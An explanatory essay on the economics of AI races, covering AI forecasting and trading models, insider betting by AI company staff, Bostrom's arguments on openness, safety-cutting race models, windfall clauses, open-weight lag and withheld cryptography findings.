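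AI also makes forecasts much cheaper. Alexander paid $8 for one that took five minutes, while a team of human superforecasters might charge tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. Cheaper research does not necessarily reduce total spending on a race. If the cost of competing for the $100 harvest prize falls from $20 to $5, the race can support 20 firms instead of five, and together they still spend $100. Spending falls only if the prize shrinks or something keeps new firms out.

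But cheap forecasts are also available to people making decisions rather than bets. A charity can now get a forecast about a project that would never have justified hiring a team of experts. These users often need conditional forecasts, such as how demand will change if they build a second factory. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the things researchers have not yet shown AI can do well. The forecasts that AI has been shown to make well are therefore more obviously useful for betting than for choosing between plans.

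### Does better AI lead to an endless race?

Trading firms might keep buying better AI just because their rivals do. In *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, Shimao (2026) built a model in which the reward for doing so shrinks. All investors see the same public record of past prices, payouts and economic data, and each also has an imperfect private clue about what an asset will pay. Better AI extracts more from the public record. For example, one investor might visit a supplier and learn that orders are unexpectedly strong, while another uses AI to find a subtle pattern in published reports. Both can make money, but only the first has found a fact that wasn't already public.

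In the model, an investor's trade responds to the private clue in proportion to β/(γv), where β is how far the clue moves the investor's forecast, γ is how much the investor dislikes risk, and v is the uncertainty that remains. Better AI lowers β, because an investor who can already predict strong sales from public reports learns less from the supplier. It also lowers v, which encourages larger trades. Shimao proved that the fall in β matters more when investors first deploy the better AI, provided the clue and the asset's payoff depend on the same underlying condition.

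For example, suppose the public record leaves a variance of 1 in the investor's estimate of that condition, the clue has an error variance of 1, and the payoff has another unit of variance that nobody can predict. Then β is 0.5 and v is 1.5, so with γ equal to 1 the response is 0.33. If better AI halves the variance left by the public record, β falls to 0.33 and v to 1.33. The response drops to 0.25, even though the investor's forecast has improved.

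When investors trade less on their clues, informed trades become harder to distinguish from random buying and selling. Shimao measured this as the precision of the new information in prices. In a numerical example, that precision fell from 2.47 before advanced AI arrived to 2.26 when investors first used it, and to 2.07 after they retrained their algorithms on the changed prices, a total drop of about 16%. In one of Shimao's examples, much of the further loss during retraining came from investors who had not bought the better AI but had retrained on prices changed by other investors' AI.

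But those prices also reflect more of the analysis done by advanced AI, which helps people who cannot do it themselves. Shimao studied the spread of advanced AI both in a market calculated from equations and in one where neural networks learned from market data and then traded.

| As advanced AI spreads | Calculated market | Neural-network market |
|---|---|---|
| What an observer with limited tools gains from seeing the price | Rises about 36% | Rises 12.4% |
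| What an observer with advanced tools gains from seeing the price | Falls about 13% | Falls 6.8% |
| Benefit to one investor of upgrading | Falls from 0.0233 to 0.0102 | Falls from 0.0213 to 0.0119 |

In the neural-network market, the benefit of upgrading falls by 44% (last row), because rivals' trades have already put much of the same analysis into the price. This weakens the incentive to race. The same doesn't happen in a race for speed, since a faster rival's trades do nothing to help a slower firm arrive first. The neural-network figures are averages of only three training runs, taken after six rounds of retraining. When Shimao used fresh data in each round, the networks' behaviour kept drifting, so the market might look different after more rounds.

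Shimao also looked for the same pattern outside simulated markets. In 58,807 quarterly earnings forecasts for US companies, adding current market data reduced a simple statistical model's error by 0.60% and a richer model's by 0.14%. In a separate test with 50 cases, when both models received the same hypothetical private estimate, GPT-6.1 Sol changed its forecasts about 6% less than the older GPT-5.2 did. Both results suggest that better tools make extra information less valuable, but neither measures how much trading firms gain by upgrading.

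The 44% fall is good evidence against an endless race of this kind, but it measures private gain. Suppose 100 investors can each pay 0.01 for an upgrade worth 0.0119 to them, so they all have reason to buy it. If they do, and most of their gain comes at other traders' expense, the community has spent 1 unit and received little in return. Shimao's result does not show how much of the gain is such a transfer, so we cannot use it to judge whether total spending is too high.

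The effect on prices is also hard to judge. News of strong orders at a supplier could lead a company to expand sooner, so it matters if less of this kind of news reaches prices. But a small lender who can't afford advanced AI gets a better summary of public data from prices without paying for it. The model also assumes that investors get their clues for free, so it doesn't show whether fewer people would visit suppliers once AI had made those visits less profitable.

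### Trading on advance knowledge of AI

Employees of AI companies are in a position like Eli Whitney's because they know about a new model before its release affects share prices and prediction markets. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets such as Polymarket, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company forbids staff to use such information for personal gain. It did not disclose the trades, so it is unclear whether they concerned an unreleased model.

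In a larger case, though not one about AI progress, US authorities charged a Google employee with insider trading over Polymarket bets that won more than $1 million (Hively, 2026, *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*). They allege that he used the company's search data.

A bet that reveals a model's release date a few days early would probably not change any productive decision. Few businesses could adjust their plans in that time, and the winnings would come from people who bet without the inside information. News that a model will make some product obsolete next year could stop a company from building a factory to make that product, but the developer could announce this without any employee betting on it. Betting by insiders also creates a problem because an employee who has bet on a release date may be able to delay the release, whereas people who bet on the weather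 can't change it.

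## Does the Hirshleifer effect give a reason to keep AI development less open?

Openness in AI development can mean sharing code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), research, data, safety methods, or information about capabilities or plans, and a developer can decide on each separately. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), Bostrom argues that sharing some of these could make advanced AI more dangerous. He cites Hirshleifer once, for a point that favours openness and is unrelated to insurance.

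An old objection to openness is that companies will stop paying for research if they have to give away the results. Bostrom replies that some rewards would remain. Rivals need time to copy an idea even when it is free, and researchers build reputations by publishing. A company may also own something that the idea makes more valuable, like a mining company that invents a way to reach its own ore. Citing Hirshleifer, Bostrom adds that even a brief period of sole knowledge lets an innovator trade before the news is out, as Eli Whitney could have done with cotton.

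A company can earn the trading reward only if it has time to trade between learning something and publishing it. Bostrom's example of extreme openness is a lab with webcams and microphones that are always on. A company run that way would have little time to trade before outsiders learned what it knew. He doesn't claim that the remaining rewards would pay for as much research as companies do now. The 2017 journal version of Bostrom's paper uses Hirshleifer in the same way, and its notes don't mention him.

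### Bostrom's own argument against some openness

Bostrom worries that openness would make competition between AI developers closer. If they can all use the same algorithms and code, they will differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front. Suppose the leader has a working system but needs six more months to build and test a way of controlling it. It can take that time if it is a year ahead, but if it is only a month ahead, it would lose first place by waiting, perhaps to someone less careful. The same problem arises if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Having more teams near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly argues that the spread of powerful AI increases the number of developers who would have to agree to a pause.

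This is an argument against sharing code and scientific results. Bostrom thinks that openness about safety methods "seems unambiguously good" if it doesn't reveal too much else. He also generally welcomes openness about goals and governance, because developers who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners. He is undecided about openness about capabilities, which would help governments and the public prepare but might intensify the race.

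Bostrom grants that sharing code also has safety benefits. Developers get constant feedback on what their systems can do but much less on whether the systems are safe. This makes it easier for developers to fool themselves about safety, and outsiders can correct them. Openness also makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself. Bostrom suggests that a project could stay open while advanced AI is far off and become closed later. But he notes that a policy of openness doesn't guarantee that a project will share anything if its owner can reverse the policy.

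### Is it safer not to know how far ahead a rival is?

On capabilities, Bostrom cites a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, there is a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

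With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, both teams choose complete safety if neither knows even its own capability. A team that cut its safety level by 0.1 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, it would run a 10% risk of disaster, which cancels the gain.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability, so weak teams take the most risk. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. If it took more precautions than that, its rival could overtake it by taking none.

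Suppose the leader's capability is 1.5 and its rival's is 1.2. A leader who knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% risk of disaster. Once both know how close they are, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3, and the risk rises to 70%. If the rival's capability were 0.5 instead, the same knowledge would reduce the risk from 25% to zero, because the leader's advantage would be large enough for complete safety. Knowing each other's capability therefore raises the risk when rivals are close and lowers it when they are far apart. The table gives the average risk over all possible capabilities, calculated from the model's equations.

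| What the two teams know | Risk of disaster if e = 1 and μ = 2 | Risk of disaster if e = 0.5 and μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both columns, but it is hard to see how a policy could create it, since developers test their own models. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real teams were close to that state because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. A rule requiring teams to publish their capabilities would move them from knowing only their own capability to knowing everyone's, which raises the risk in one column and lowers it in the other.

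The model can also represent Bostrom's worry about shared code. If both teams know that their capabilities are 1.5 and 0.5, the leader is completely safe. If shared code then lifts the rival to 1.2, the risk rises from zero to 70%, although nobody has learned anything new about who is ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a later model of races between countries, similarly finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing technology as a way to build trust, which lowers enmity. If enmity fell to 0.3, a lead of 0.3 would again be enough for complete safety.

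### What changes when luck matters

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two countries. A number m, which they call decisiveness, sets how reliably a lead in performance brings victory:

Chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

A lead of 0.3 wins 57% of the time if m is 1, and 95% of the time if m is 10. Emery-Xu and colleagues confirmed that complete ignorance is never riskier than knowing only one's own capability. But they found that whether public knowledge is harmful depends on how much luck affects who wins. In their main example, which has high enmity, publishing everyone's capabilities increases the risk only if m is above 6, where a lead of 0.3 wins about 86% of the time. Below that, publishing makes the race safer, because cutting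 safety adds little to a country's chance of winning, even if it knows the race is close.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile arsenal, and the United States, believing itself far behind, built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this build-up. By contrast, the launch of the satellite Sputnik showed publicly that the Soviet Union was ahead in a close contest, and the United States sped up its own programme. These cases show how the model works but don't test it, since other cases might not fit.

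*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development in a game of at least five rounds. Falling behind led players to develop unsafely. If this is also true of players who are very far behind, publishing capabilities would calm a race less than the models predict.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect luck to matter most in new fields, and least near the end of a race or when a technology improves on an existing one. Their results favour publishing capabilities early and keeping them private late, which resembles Bostrom's suggestion for code. Leading AI developers now mostly improve on earlier models, which suggests that AI is in the late stage, but the conclusion depends on decisiveness, which is hard to measure. Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to debate the risks, according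 to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which warns that racing is likely to promote secrecy.

### Agreements to share the gains

Ignorance can help people both in these models and in Hirshleifer's, but for different reasons. An early announcement hurt the two farmers only by taking away their chance to insure each other. The racing teams have no insurance to lose, and they don't dislike risk. Ignorance helps them because it gives them less reason to cut safety, which makes a disaster less likely. It would help in this way even if no team wanted to make a deal with another.

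An agreement to share the gains from AI is closer to the farmers' deal. Under the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, developers promise to give a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Hirshleifer's reasoning and Bostrom's unveiling hazard both suggest that developers will sign more readily before anyone knows who will win. This is an inference, and a detailed model of the clause partly contradicts it.

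*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The clause makes the winner give away much of the prize, so firms have less to gain by winning and all of them spend more on safety. Bova and colleagues compared an early clause, which firms sign before they know any capabilities, with a late one, which they sign when they know everyone's. They asked how much firms must value the donations, compared with keeping the money, before they will sign a clause strong enough to guarantee complete safety.

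With two firms, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, their equations imply that firms will sign early if a donated dollar is worth at least 58 cents to them. The average threshold for a late clause is lower, at 41 cents, because firms that know how close the race is can choose the smallest pledge that makes it safe. At e = 1, the early threshold is slightly lower than the late one, at 29 cents compared with 34. Bova and colleagues conclude that late clauses are usually easier to negotiate, but still advise against waiting.

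However, their average for late clauses includes races in which the leader is so far ahead that it would choose complete safety anyway. At e = 0.5 this happens 56% of the time. The leader then gains nothing from the clause and, by their equations, would not pledge anything. This does no harm to safety, but it means the leader doesn't share the gains when it is clearly going to win. So Hirshleifer's reasoning about timing still holds if the aim is to share the gains, even though a late clause may work well if the aim is to prevent a disaster.

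The value of such sharing depends on how much people dislike risk, and ordinary people dislike it, unlike the firms in this model. In a note, Bostrom suggests that getting a small share of a far richer future instead of none could matter much more to a person than getting a large share instead of a small one. People who feel this way would gain a great deal from an early promise to share, as the farmers would.

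But this is only a reason to sign before learning who is ahead, not a reason to withhold code. Shared code keeps developers closer together and the winner uncertain for longer, which should make an agreement easier to reach. Keeping capabilities secret may not preserve the chance of a deal either, because each developer knows its own results, and one that thinks it is far ahead will refuse to sign (adverse selection). Bostrom treats a lasting commitment to openness as a way of sharing the gains, because developers who expect to receive the technology anyway lose less by coming second.

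### How far behind are open-weight models?

How openness affects the race depends on what developers release. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) write in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* that closed models are several months ahead of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and that weaker models tend to be more open. Their economic model suggests a commercial reason. The developer of a strong model can charge for access, so it keeps the model closed. The developer of a weaker one may do better by opening it partly, so that other companies adapt and improve it.

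Regulation can change this choice. The EU AI Act, for example, exempts open-source AI models from some disclosure and documentation requirements, unless the developer makes money from them. In the economic model, a regulator sets how open an AI model must be to qualify for an exemption and what the developer of a closed one must pay. Which of the two influences the developer more depends on how good the AI model already is. The economic model includes only one general-purpose developer, though, so it cannot show how release affects a race between developers.

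A gap of several months is about as long as the pause in Bostrom's example. A leader that stopped for six months could therefore lose most or all of its lead over everyone who builds on open weights, and withholding weights might preserve more of it. But other companies with closed models may be much closer behind, and a leader that keeps its own weights secret does little to slow companies that can already build models as good. Another drawback is that withholding weights keeps out safety researchers as well as rivals. In the model of Qiu and colleagues, the cost of improving someone else's AI model rises without limit as access to it shrinks to nothing, and researchers who want to examine an AI model closely face much the same obstacle.

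### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A recent case of withheld research has a different justification. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods.

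The danger here is misuse, because anyone who learned the methods might be able to attack systems that still relied on the weak cryptography. That danger would exist even if there were no race between developers and nobody wanted insurance. The joint statement reveals that the weaknesses exist, which gives other organisations a reason to switch to newer standards that don't share them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Attackers also learn from the statement that there are weaknesses to find, but this helps them much less than a working method would.

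Anthropic had published similar research a few months earlier in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them gave criminals little to exploit. Concern about misuse, unlike a general preference for secrecy, explains why the company published in July but withheld its methods in December.

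Withholding the methods gives people more time to prepare, though perhaps not much. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and they note in their statement that American labs are not the only ones doing research. Secrecy also lets insiders trade on what they know, a problem Hirshleifer would have recognised. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption rattled markets. Anyone who knew about the weaknesses beforehand could have traded on them, and the longer such findings stay secret, the longer insiders have that chance.
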